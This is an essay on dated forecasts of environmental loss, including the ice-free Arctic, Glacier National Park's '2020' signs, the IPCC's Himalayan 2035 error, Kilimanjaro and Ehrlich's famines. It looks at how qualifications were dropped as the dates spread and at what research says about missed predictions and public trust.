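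In their 2018 review, Notz and Stroeve concluded that future emissions must stay below 500 billion tonnes to keep the chance of an ice-free summer under 5 percent in any given year. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would pass that limit in about 2031.

### Recent estimates compared

Some forecasters do not use climate models. Diebold and Rudebusch (2019), in *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic*, fitted statistical models to past observations and gave about a 60 percent chance of an ice-free September within two decades. Like Wadhams, they assumed that the past pattern of loss would continue, but unlike him they stated a probability and allowed for random variation and uncertainty in the fitted curve. They thought climate models might be seriously wrong to project such a slow transition to an ice-free Arctic.

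The estimates below differ partly because they are not all for the same event.

| Estimate | Method | What falls below 1 million km² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahn and colleagues, 2016 | 40 runs of one model, high emissions | September extent | 2032–2053 |
| Diebold and Rudebusch | Statistical models | September extent | about 60% chance by 2039 |
| Notz and the SIMIP Community | Selected models, high emissions | September area | 2015–2052 |
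| Kim and colleagues | Scaled models, four scenarios | September area, averaged across models | 2030s–2050s |
| Jahn and colleagues, 2024 | Review of published estimates | September extent or area | possible in the 2020s or 2030s, likely by 2050 |
| Heuzé and Jahn | 366 runs of 11 models, five scenarios | Area on a single day | median of 24 years after a year like 2023 |

The first ice-free September could be a freak event, with ice returning the next summer. Jahn and colleagues therefore give a separate range, 2035 to 2067, for when the Arctic becomes consistently ice-free, which means that an ice-free September is likely in any given year. This comes only a few years after the first ice-free September under high emissions, but about 15 years after it under low emissions.

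Ice-free Septembers become more frequent as the planet warms. If the first one came at 1.5°C of global warming, another would probably not follow for several decades. At 2°C they would come every two or three years, and above 3°C almost every year. Cutting emissions can therefore make ice-free Septembers much rarer, even if it hardly delays the first one.

### Whether the pause has moved the dates

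The observations behind these corrections end in 2014 for Notz and the SIMIP Community and in 2019 for Kim and colleagues. *Revisiting the Last Ice Area projections* (2025), a study of the region where summer ice should survive longest, still repeats the ranges from the 2024 review.

The pause in ice loss has ruled out the earliest dates in the selected models' range, which began in 2015, because no September up to 2026 has been ice-free. The pause has less effect on the later dates, because the model runs with similar pauses had nearly caught up with the others by the mid-2030s.

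Methods that rely on the observed trend are more sensitive to recent data. If Kim and colleagues added the years since 2019, their scaling factor would probably fall and their dates would move later. A statistical curve would also flatten. In the emissions calculation above, starting from 2026 instead of 2019 moved the date seven years later because the ice had not shrunk between those years.

The pause also weakens the complaint that climate models lose ice too slowly. In 2007, no model run had lost as much ice since 1953 as the real Arctic had, but over the 20 years to 2024, most runs lost more than the real Arctic did. Chance affected the real ice in both periods, so neither comparison shows whether the models' long-term response is right.

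### An ice-free day before 2030

Heuzé and Jahn asked how quickly the Arctic could go from its 2023 condition to a single ice-free day. In September 2023 the ice area reached a minimum of 3.39 million square kilometres. In each of the 366 runs, they found the last year with a minimum at least that large and counted the years from then to the first ice-free day.

The median time was 24 years and the mean was 29. Nine runs took six years or less: one took three years, two took four, two took five and four took six. The researchers studied these nine closely to learn what could cause such a fast loss. They write, "we are not suggesting that ice-free conditions will be reached this quickly".

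Jahn and colleagues estimate that weather like that of 2007 or 2012 could produce an ice-free September only after the typical ice area has fallen to about 2 million square kilometres. In all nine fast runs, the five-year average of September extent first fell by more than 0.3 million square kilometres a year for several years. The fastest comparable decline observed in the Arctic, in the 2000s, was 0.23 million square kilometres a year.

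The final push came from a run of unusual weather:

- **Autumn and early winter.** In most of the years beforehand, the air cooled late and warm spells continued into December, so less new ice formed.
- **The last winter.** It was warm, and temperatures north of 80°N kept rising above −20°C, a level more typical of spring.
- **The last spring.** High-pressure systems held warm air over the central Arctic for days, often with temperatures above freezing.
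- **The last summer.** It was warm or very warm, and in six of the nine runs storms crossed the weakened ice, especially in the final weeks.

Each of these events is possible, and warming makes them more common, but they would have to come one after another while the ice is already shrinking fast. Emissions over the next few years would make little difference to whether this happens. The three fastest runs all had low emissions, although in all nine runs the planet had warmed by at least 1.5°C when the first ice-free day came.

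Nine of the 366 runs were fast, or about 2.5 percent, but that figure depends heavily on how many runs each modelling centre happened to provide, so it is not the probability of an ice-free day within six years. One model supplied 205 of the runs, and only two of those were fast. Another had three fast runs out of ten, and seven of the eleven models had none.

The count also restarts whenever the ice recovers to its 2023 level, which probably happened in 2026. The minimum extent that year was 4.60 million square kilometres, higher than even the September 2023 average of 4.24 million. If the count starts in 2026, only the fastest run would have an ice-free day before 2030.

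The pause does not rule out such a fast loss. All nine runs went through 10 to 15 years with little or no trend, much like the real Arctic's pause, before the ice collapsed. Heuzé and Jahn suggest the ice area at the end of July as a warning sign. In these runs, it had fallen to 3.39 million square kilometres by then in the year of the first ice-free day, about six weeks earlier in the season than the real ice reached that level in 2023.

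## How estimates became fixed dates, and what missed dates do to trust

Climate models give a range of years for the first ice-free September, and Hall and Fagre's glacier model gave 2030 for only one basin and one scenario. Most people heard a single year, without the range or the conditions. Scientists, reporters, politicians and park staff left out qualifications as they passed the estimates on, and some added details that no researcher had calculated.

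### How 2020 got onto the park's signs

The claim that the whole park would lose its glaciers predates the paper used to support it, which Hall and Fagre published in 2003. In 2002, the Los Angeles Times article *Glacier Park on Thin Ice* reported that scientists expected the park to have no glaciers "in 30 years". The article also gave a reason for doubt. Fagre's team had rephotographed 17 glaciers from the spots where earlier visitors took pictures, and four small, shaded ones had not changed.

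The 2003 paper covered a basin with five named glaciers, but later accounts rarely describe it that way. USGS's *Retreat of Glaciers in Glacier National Park*, a web page from about 2010, applies the 2030 date to "some of the park's largest glaciers" and calls it "only one model prediction". In 2019 the Flathead Beacon wrote that the paper predicted all the remaining glaciers would disappear by 2030. Officials who later explained the mistake understated the number of glaciers instead. The National Park Service describes the paper as covering two glaciers, and Caitlyn Florentine of USGS spoke of one in a radio interview with Bolton (2020), *Glacier Park's Glaciers Have Shrunk, But They Haven't Disappeared*.

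The 2020 date reached a wide audience in March 2009, when Fagre told National Geographic News, "What we've been saying now is 2020" (Minard, 2009). He based this on aerial surveys and photographs, and on local temperatures that had risen twice as fast as the model assumed. He said he might revise the date slightly once his team had measured the glaciers' mass and updated the model. Minard also interviewed Andrew Fountain of Portland State University, who was wary of predicting the end of any glacier. Fountain pointed out that drifting snow sustains glaciers in Colorado where the climate alone would not.

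That same month, Chang summarised the story for a Los Angeles Times blog in *Glacier National Park's vanishing ice sheets*. She wrote that the glaciers "are now expected to be gone by 2020" and did not mention Fountain or the possible revision.

In April 2010 the Rocky Mountain Climate Organization, an advocacy group, reported that modestly hotter summers could eliminate the glaciers "in one basin" by 2030, and that one of the study's authors now thought they might be gone in ten years. National Parks Traveler's *Climate Change Continues To Melt Glacier National Park's Icons* (2010) quoted this passage but also extended the claim to the whole park, saying that warming could melt all of the park's "rivers of ice not by 2030, but by 2020". Fagre was more careful that week, and warned only that many of the remaining glaciers might be gone by the end of the decade, according to MPR News' *2 more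 glaciers gone from Glacier National Park* (2010).

The park's own display at the St. Mary Visitor Center, titled "Goodbye to the Glaciers", was the least careful version. It said "computer models indicate the glaciers will all be gone by the year 2020".

No computer model had shown that. Hall and Fagre's model had some ice left in the basin in 2020, even in the fast scenario. The date came from the researchers' informal judgement that the melting was ahead of the model. The display presented the date as a computer's result and left out the basin, the scenario and the word "might".

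### What the park did when the date became outdated

The signs had been up for more than a decade by January 2020, according to CNN's *Glacier National Park is replacing signs*. Gina Kurzmen, a park spokeswoman, told CNN that USGS had told the park in 2017 that it no longer expected the glaciers to melt so soon, because the forecast model had changed. She said the park couldn't change the signs at once because its maintenance budgets were tight.

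The park replaced the St. Mary display in 2019. In January 2020, Kurzmen told CNN that the park was still waiting for money to change signs at two other locations, but WKBW's *Glacier National Park to remove all 'glaciers will be gone by 2020'* reported that only one outdoor panel at St. Mary remained. By either account, visitors could read the old date for at least two years after the park learned it was wrong.

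The new text gives no date. It says the glaciers are consistently shrinking and that "when they will completely disappear depends on how and when we act." The statement about timing is defensible, but it could give visitors too much hope. In 2019 a USGS fact sheet described the continued retreat of the park's small glaciers as "certain".

Park officials gave two explanations for the change. The superintendent, Jeff Mow, told National Parks Traveler's *Traveler's View* (2019) that several unusually snowy winters had slowed the glaciers' retreat since about 2010. In 2020 Kurzmen cited the change in the model, and Florentine told Bolton that the 2003 model had lacked information such as ice thickness.

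The snow cannot be the main reason, because in 2005, before those winters, the basin's five named glaciers still covered nearly twice the area that the fast scenario gives for that year. Differences in mapping are too small to explain that gap. The forecast was therefore already far off when the 2020 date began to circulate, although USGS did not publish the outlines that show this until 2017.

The park also changed the display without announcing it. A spokesperson said the Park Service does not usually issue press releases about new signs. Roger Roots, a former Libertarian candidate in Montana, wrote a widely shared blog post accusing officials of "scrambling to hide or replace" their claims. Yale Climate Connections' *Fact check* (2019) recounts that other bloggers wrote that the park was concealing the growth of its glaciers. But USGS measurements up to 2015 showed that every named glacier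 had lost area.

Fagre could have explained this, but when National Parks Traveler asked to interview him, USGS communications staff declined and referred the request to Park Service headquarters. A Park Service spokesman said only that the park continually updates its exhibits. The park's visitor centre displayed the 2020 date for most of Mow's nearly six years as superintendent, but Mow said he had never used the date in that job and had never heard Fagre use it for the whole park.

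"People focus too much on the date, but the basic story is still true," Fagre says in NASA's *World of Change*. He expected most of the glaciers to be "small insignificant lumps of ice" as 2030 approached, with some remnants lasting another 10 to 15 years. By this account, bits of ice in 2040 would contradict the sign but not his forecast.

### From "if this trend persists" to "will be gone"

Maslowski, like the people who repeated his Arctic date, sometimes simplified it by leaving out its condition. He said "if this trend persists" in 2006, but not when he spoke to reporters in December 2007. The condition was back on a slide for a symposium in Japan in June 2008, according to a reader who quoted the slide in the comments on Hot Topic's *Once upon a time there was an ocean*. Two months later he left it out again when he spoke to The Observer.

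In December 2007, the BBC's *Arctic summers ice-free 'by 2013'* reported that Arctic waters "could" be ice-free in summer within five or six years. Two versions of the story survive, published about eight hours apart under the same headline. In the later one, Mark Serreze of NSIDC calls Maslowski "probably a little aggressive", because natural variability can slow the loss for a few years, but adds that he would not be surprised if Maslowski turned out to be right. Olney (2014), *Summer Arctic Ice to Be Gone by 2013*, is a radio programme's summary of the same research. It carries a later date but describes the 2007 meeting, and it goes further than the BBC, stating that the ice "will be gone from the Arctic Ocean all summer long".

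That week Al Gore, the former US vice president, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize. In his *Nobel Lecture*, he cited one study in which the summer ice could be gone in less than 22 years and another, by "U.S. Navy researchers", in which it could happen "in as little as 7 years". He then repeated the shorter figure: "Seven years from now." In a video that Snopes later checked, Gore left out the word "summer". Leaving out that word is a much larger error than getting the year wrong, because the ocean would still freeze every winter.

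Gore made his most famous statement about Arctic sea ice on 14 December 2009, at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen. He said some models suggested a 75 percent chance that the north polar ice cap would be completely ice-free during some summer months within five to seven years. His office later said he had meant *nearly* ice-free, because some ice would survive in places such as channels between islands, according to *Gore at climate talks*, the Red Deer Advocate's news report from the conference.

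Maslowski, whose work Gore was citing, objected to the probability. "I would never try to estimate likelihood at anything as exact as this," he told The Times of London, according to Nguyen (2023), *Chart on Arctic sea ice extent has no bearing on Al Gore*. Gore had told the conference that the figures were "fresh", but his office replied that the 75 percent was a "ballpark figure" Maslowski had given him in a conversation several years earlier.

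The years did have a basis in Maslowski's work. National Review, a conservative magazine critical of Gore, reprinted a passage from a Danish Climate Centre handout published 12 days before the speech. The handout cited Maslowski for an autumn that "could become near ice free between 2011 and 2016", explained that this estimate came from extending a trend, and gave no probability. Gore left out the word "near" and the trend, and added a probability that made the estimate sound like the result of a statistical calculation.

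People who corrected Gore also changed what he had said. In December 2009 he gave a range of five to seven years, which means 2014 to 2016. Nguyen's fact-check puts his deadline earlier, in 2013, though the ice outlasted both deadlines.

### The Navy's prediction that wasn't the Navy's

Maslowski taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, and in 2008 The Observer mentioned that his team had used US Navy supercomputers. By 2013 some reporters had presented his estimate as an official forecast. Nafeez Ahmed published a Guardian blog post headlined "US Navy predicts summer ice free Arctic by 2016". A local newspaper, the Monterey County Weekly, attributed the same date to the school's new Regional Arctic System Model and called it 84 years ahead of schedule.

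Pidcock corrected the story for Carbon Brief on 12 December 2013 and reported Maslowski's statement that the date came from neither the Navy nor the new model. Ahmed had quoted the 2012 paper's sentence giving the date, including the "± 3 years". But his post also described the new model, which simulates how the atmosphere, ocean, ice, rivers and vegetation interact, so readers would reasonably have thought that a more advanced model had confirmed the early date.

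The 84 years came from comparing 2016 with 2100. Pidcock pointed out that models that roughly matched the observed ice loss gave a date of about 2050, which would have cut the gap to 34 years.

The Navy's official expectation was much later. Rear Admiral David Titley, its chief oceanographer, had told his superiors to expect four weeks of basically ice-free conditions in the mid to late 2030s, according to ThinkProgress' *Arctic sea ice volume*. A week after Pidcock's correction, Fondriest's *Navy researchers say Arctic may have no summer ice by 2016* (2013) still attributed the 2016 date to the new model.

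The same kinds of detail went missing in both cases:

| Missing detail | Glacier National Park | Arctic Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The fast-warming scenario | "If this trend persists" |
| Range or doubt | Fagre's expected revision | Plus or minus three years |
| Place | One basin | Ice surviving near Greenland and Canada |
| Definition | Whether "gone" means melted or no longer moving | A fall of over 80 percent in volume |
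| Origin | An informal judgement became "computer models" | A trend calculation became a new Navy model |

### Why the earliest year in a range usually fails

A scientist who says the Arctic could be ice-free "as early as 2032" is not wrong if the ice lasts until 2050. But many listeners will remember only 2032 and think the forecast failed.

Only one of the 40 model runs that Jahn and colleagues published in 2016 had an ice-free September as early as 2032. If the model represented the Arctic perfectly, a reporter who quoted only that year would be giving a date by which an ice-free September had about a 1 in 40 chance of happening.

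Choosing the most alarming of several studies makes the problem worse. Suppose ten research groups estimate the same date without bias, each with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of ten years. The earliest of the ten estimates will, on average, be about 15 years too early. A journalist who always reports the most alarming study will therefore publish dates much too early, even if every group has done its work well. Real groups share data and models, so their errors are less independent and the effect is smaller.

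Both of the famous dates came about in a similar way. Almost nobody quoted Hall and Fagre's slow scenario, in which the basin still had glaciers in 2100. Maslowski's 2012 paper called 2016 a lower bound, but Wadhams treated it as the expected date. He told news outlets and a parliamentary committee that the Arctic Ocean would be almost entirely free of ice by that summer, as Carbon Brief's *Arguing over when the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free* reports.

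Reporters who include a range can also mislead readers when researchers disagree about methods. Overland and Wang compared three methods, which gave dates spanning at least 20 years (summarised in ARCUS 2013, the newsletter of an American consortium of Arctic researchers). Quoting "2020 to 2040" would have made the disagreement look like the error margin of a single forecast.

### Are deadlines worth the risk?

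Campaigners had a reason to prefer an early date. Maslowski's forecast came out while governments were negotiating over emissions in Bali. Neil Hamilton of the conservation group WWF called the news "the most compelling argument for deep cuts to emissions, now", in a statement republished by Pick-upau (2007). Stephen Saunders, president of the Rocky Mountain Climate Organization, hoped his 2010 report would build support for action by showing people that a place they loved was under threat.

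The case for a deadline is that climate change is slow and its worst effects are distant, so people can put off acting. A date gives them a reason to act now and lets voters check whether a government has kept its promise. Some dates also follow from arithmetic. If the world can emit only a certain amount of carbon dioxide before it passes a chosen temperature, dividing that amount by current annual emissions gives the number of years left.

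A deadline for action is different from a forecast of disaster. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting global net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Many campaigners and politicians shortened this condition for meeting a goal to "12 years" to prevent catastrophe, which sounds like a prediction about 2030.

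In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama, Rob Bellamy, Oliver Geden, Warren Pearce and Mike Hulme argued that the IPCC's report did not justify such a fixed deadline and that the IPCC should openly challenge it. They worried that people might lose faith in climate science, or give up, once the year had passed. They also worried that a sense of emergency could help to justify drastic measures such as solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet).

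Their argument is about what might happen, and they did not test it on the public. But the glacier and Arctic dates do show another weakness in using a forecast as a deadline, because a very early date can make action seem useless as well as urgent. Emissions cuts agreed in Bali could hardly have saved summer ice that was going to disappear by 2013, and WWF's statement suggested that the Arctic might already have passed the "point of no return". Jack Potter, the park's chief of science in 2010, told National Parks Traveler that nothing could be done about the melting glaciers: "It's going to happen, so you might as well get ready for it." Saunders looked at the same evidence and thought that lower emissions could still reduce the damage.

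A deadline for action avoids much of this trouble. "Cut emissions by 45 percent by 2030 to have a good chance of staying below 1.5°C" still makes sense if the target is missed, because every further tonne adds to the warming. A forecast that "the ice will be gone by 2013" gives people no guidance on what to do after that year.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Most of the evidence on how missed predictions affect trust comes from weather warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to pay to treat a town's roads against ice. If they did nothing and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. They saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the program recommended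 treatment on nights when the roads did not freeze.

Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but so did very low ones, since a program that rarely gives a false alarm will also miss some freezing nights. Slightly reducing the rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

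Earlier road-treatment experiments by the same two researchers more closely resemble a missed date. When forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only a single temperature grew reluctant to act on them. Those who also saw a probability were less affected, presumably because they had less reason to regard one warm night as a mistake when the forecast had included that possibility.

False alarms may also lead to more deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. They compared casualties in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado), controlling for other influences on casualties. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

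Those are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe what anyone did after hearing a warning, and places with many false alarms could differ in ways that their controls missed. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto asked people directly in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, published in 2019. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates did not correlate with their county's record, so they could hardly have been reacting to it.

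Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that residents' beliefs about false alarms did not match the local record, yet people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996, they found that the false alarm from the first had little influence on whether residents evacuated for the second. The size of the effect of false alarms seems to depend on the hazard, how often people receive warnings and whether researchers measure casualties, behaviour or stated intentions.

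The situations in these studies are very different from a forecast about the Arctic. A resident of Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year and can check them by looking out of the window. Hardly anyone can check the extent of sea ice that way, and it may take decades to find out whether a climate forecast was right. Most people learn of a failed forecast from someone who wants to make a point about it. In 2023, Alex Epstein, who runs a think tank that advocates for fossil fuels, posted Gore's 2009 statement on Facebook next to a chart of sea ice. Those who saw the post may have already distrusted climate scientists, in which case the failed forecast only confirmed their view.

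### Does admitting uncertainty help?

If missed dates damage trust, forecasters could protect themselves by giving a range of dates, though the public might take any uncertainty as a sign that scientists do not know what they are talking about.

Lauren Howe and colleagues tested this in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019). They showed predictions of sea level rise to a nationally representative sample of 1,174 Americans. Some participants read a single best estimate, some also read a worst case, and others read both a best and a worst case. Compared with the single estimate, giving both the best and worst cases increased trust in scientists and acceptance of the message, but adding only the worst case did not.

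This is further evidence against using "as early as", which gives an audience only one end of the range. But the benefit of the two-sided range disappeared when the researchers also told participants that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. People seemed to welcome uncertainty more when it had clear limits.

The park's new display is closer to the second kind. It replaced a false date with no date, even though the Park Service had a range. In 2019 the Park Service referred National Parks Traveler to web pages with model projections that "certain studied" glaciers would disappear between 2030 and 2080. A sign with that range would have shown visitors how uncertain the timing was and how soon the loss might come. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that visitors might also have trusted it more, but the experiment measured reactions immediately after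 reading, so it could not show what happens to trust when a prediction fails.

No published study appears to have measured how the missed glacier or Arctic dates affected public trust. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, who collected dated forecasts of climate catastrophe, warned that such failures harm scientists' credibility but did not measure the harm. Roots's viral post and Epstein's use of Gore's words show that critics found the misses useful. To find out whether the misses changed anyone's mind, researchers would need surveys from before and after a date passed, or an experiment in which everyone reads a new forecast but only some participants are first told about the old sign.

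## Other dated predictions of environmental catastrophe, failed and fulfilled

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 dated forecasts of climate catastrophe, and every one whose date had passed by the end of 2020 was wrong. But some dated environmental predictions came true. A Bolivian glacier disappeared as researchers had predicted, though about six years sooner, and climate models have projected global warming fairly well since 1970. How good the record looks depends heavily on which predictions one counts.

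### The 79 forecasts

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examined 79 forecasts made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The target dates of 48 of them, or 61 percent, had passed by the end of 2020. About 43 percent of the 79 did not mention any uncertainty about the date, according to a university news release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, and other people did so in less than half of theirs.

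Rode and Fischbeck also measured each forecast's visibility by counting its search results. Forecasts that acknowledged uncertainty tended to have fewer. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media's preference for non-scientists may be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science", because reporters want a firm date and scientists are less willing to give one. Fame could also explain part of the pattern. Prince Charles, one of the repeat forecasters in the collection, would get many search results whether or not he hedged.

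The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. Rode and Fischbeck take this to mean that the apocalypse is always about 20 years off. Because of a selection effect, the expired group overrepresents people who were willing to name an early date. Since only 11 forecasts predate 2000, at least 37 of the 48 expired ones must date from 2000 or later, and to expire by the end of 2020 they had to name a year no more than about two decades ahead. Forecasts from the same period with more distant dates are still open.

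The collection also has six times as many forecasts from the last two decades as from the three decades before that. People may have become much more willing to make them, but recent statements are also much easier to find online.

The collection also mixes forecasts with deadlines for action. Prince Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people failed to act, and in 2009 he gave the world 96 months to do so. When that deadline passed in 2017, nobody could check whether it was too late to prevent the collapse.

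Fischbeck thinks that much of the underlying climate science is solid, but that forecasters often go wrong when they predict how a physical change will affect people. The sea can rise as projected without causing the predicted disaster if people build defences or move.

The uniform failure is also partly due to what the forecasts predict. "Truly apocalyptic forecasts can only ever be observed in their failure," Rode says, since nobody would be left to record a success. He and Fischbeck advise scientists to regularly make smaller, shorter-term predictions about many climate variables, so the public can learn how accurate they are.

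### The Himalayan glaciers and 2035

In 2007 the IPCC reported that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high" if the planet kept warming at its current rate. The sentence appeared in the volume by Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, and not in the volume on physical science. It had no model or measurement behind it. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, traced where it came from:

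1. In a 1996 paper, the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov wrote that all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by **2350**.
2. In April 1999 the Indian magazine Down to Earth attributed the same areas to him but gave the year as **2035**, in an article about the Himalayas. It also quoted a report by another glaciologist, Syed Iqbal Hasnain, as saying that the region's glaciers would very likely be gone by 2035. The report, which was never published, contains nothing like that quotation.
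3. New Scientist printed the 2035 date later that year, also attributing it to Hasnain. WWF cited New Scientist in a 2005 report.
4. The IPCC's writers reproduced the Down to Earth passage almost word for word, but cited WWF.

An arithmetic error shows that the IPCC copied Down to Earth rather than WWF's report. Pindari Glacier retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year. Down to Earth divided by 21 years instead and got 135 metres a year. The IPCC's table has the same wrong figure, while WWF's report has the right one.

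Anyone who knew the size of the Himalayan glaciers could have spotted the error. They cover about 33,000 square kilometres, so the 100,000 that would supposedly be left in 2035 was three times their actual area. The passage also contradicted itself by predicting first that the glaciers would vanish and then that they would lose 80 percent of their area. David Saltz, an ecologist who reviewed the draft, wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The writers acknowledged the point but did not change the text. Japan's government questioned the stated likelihood, and Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who worked on the physical science volume, says he warned the IPCC in 2006. In eight of their replies to comments on this part of the second draft, the writers said only that they had made revisions, but in five of those cases they had changed nothing.

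The error stood for nearly three years before the IPCC (2010) expressed regret in January 2010 for "poorly substantiated estimates" and said it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, then reviewed the IPCC's procedures. Harold Shapiro, who led the review, thought the writers might have been overwhelmed by the number of comments, according to Scientific American's *Shades of "Gray Literature"*.

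Banerjee and Collins found at least one substantial error in every account they read of the mistake. Scientific American reported that India's government had challenged the sentence during drafting, but The Hindu reported that none of the critical comments came from India's government or from an Indian expert.

The region's glaciers are shrinking, but far too slowly to vanish by 2035. Across the Hindu Kush and Himalaya, they lost about 12 percent of their area and 9 percent of their ice between 1990 and 2020, according to ICIMOD's *Hindu Kush Himalaya glaciers losing ice at double the rate since 2000* (2026). To lose the rest by 2035, they would have to melt about 20 times as fast as their average over those 30 years. *Projected Glacier Mass Change in High Mountain Asia Through 2100* (Hassan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) projects losses of 11 to 40 percent of the ice present in 2000 if emissions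 are low. If emissions are high, it projects losses of 42 to 74 percent in regions such as the Pamirs and the eastern Hindu Kush.

Hall, Fagre and Maslowski calculated their dates for Glacier National Park and the Arctic, but used poor assumptions. Nobody had calculated the 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers, and a reader could have found that out by looking up the original paper.

### Kilimanjaro's ice by 2020

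Lonnie Thompson of Ohio State University and his colleagues drilled six ice cores on Kilimanjaro, Africa's highest mountain. In *Kilimanjaro ice core records* (2002), they reported that the mountain's ice fields had lost about 80 percent of their area during the 20th century. They forecast that the rest would likely disappear between 2015 and 2020 if "current climatological conditions" persisted.

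This forecast included a range, a condition and a probability stated in words, which is more than most of the Arctic forecasts included. Its weakness was that Thompson's team extrapolated the decline in the ice's area without using its thickness, which Hall and Fagre's model also left out.

In 2006 Ohio State University announced that the prediction was coming true, although the earliest predicted date was still nine years away. That year Al Gore said in his film *An Inconvenient Truth* that the snows of Kilimanjaro would be gone within the decade. PolitiFact (2022) traced his claim to the 2002 paper, so he had given an earlier date and dropped the condition.

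*A century of ice retreat on Kilimanjaro* (Cullen, Sirguey and colleagues, 2013) redrew the whole record from two old maps and a series of satellite images. Earlier researchers had fitted new outlines to old ones and so carried over old mistakes. Some of the ice in satellite images from 2003 lay outside the boundaries that earlier maps gave for previous decades. On the new maps, the ice covered 11.40 square kilometres in 1912 and 1.76 in 2011.

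Cullen and colleagues also extrapolated, but separately for three groups of glaciers on different terrain. They expected the ice on the western slopes to be gone before 2020 and most of the rest by 2040. They thought it highly unlikely that any would remain after 2060 if the climate stayed as it was.

By 2021–2022 the mountain had 0.98 square kilometres of ice left, according to FAU's *Africa’s ice is disappearing* (2024). A straight line from the 2011 figure through this one reaches zero in about 2035. The two teams may have drawn the edges of the ice differently, so 2035 is only a rough check on Cullen and colleagues' dates. Individual glaciers can shrink much faster. The magazine Nautilus reports that Furtwängler, near the summit, shrank by 70 percent between February 2020 and October 2023.

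Thompson's forecast failed, but it may turn out to be off by only 15 or 20 years, on a process that has lasted more than a century. The Himalayan date was wrong by much more.

### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, made the best-known failed forecast about people rather than ice. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Fabius Maximus' *Climate forecasts* (2018), a blog post that collects such statements, also quotes a 1969 speech in which Ehrlich said that if current trends continued, he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000.

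Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere probably killed a few million people in the 1970s, around a hundredth of the number Ehrlich had forecast. The world's death rate fell during the decade.

Ehrlich had expected population to grow faster than the food supply, but he underestimated how quickly farmers could raise yields. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, spread across Asia just as his book came out. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Birth rates also began to fall, from about five children per woman worldwide in the late 1960s to fewer than four by 1980.

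Ehrlich's forecast of famines in the 1970s can't be defended as a warning that failed because people acted on it. He had explicitly said that no new programme could prevent them, and plant breeders had begun their work long before he published. His bet on England is harder to judge, because losing one bet at even money is little evidence of a bad forecast, although few people would now think the odds were reasonable.

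In 2009 Ehrlich wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been that it was too optimistic about the future.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that people would respond to scarcity by finding more of a resource, using it better or replacing it. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, accepted and chose five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper, they bought $200 worth of each on 29 September. If the metals were worth more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they were worth less, the three would pay him.

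The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 to cover the basket's 58 percent fall in value.

Simon won clearly, but the result is weaker evidence about scarcity than people often assume. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms, and a deep recession followed. The price of tin collapsed in 1985, when an international cartel ran out of money to support it.

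In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski recalculated the bet for every ten-year period since 1900, using the same five metals, and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, near the top of another boom, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

These results do not support Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation, because a rise in the price of tungsten would not have been evidence of starvation. Metal prices depend on wars, recessions, cartels and new mines as well as on population, so price changes over ten years are a poor test of either man's theory.

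Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a better test. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet Simon that 15 environmental trends would worsen over the next decade, including global temperature and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Both sides could have won the bets they preferred, since the planet can warm while people live longer.

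### Glaciers that disappeared on time or early

Chacaltaya, a small glacier above La Paz in Bolivia, once had a ski run often called the world's highest. Edson Ramírez and colleagues reported in 2001 that the glacier had lost two thirds of its volume between 1992 and 1998 and would probably be gone within 15 years. It disappeared in 2009.

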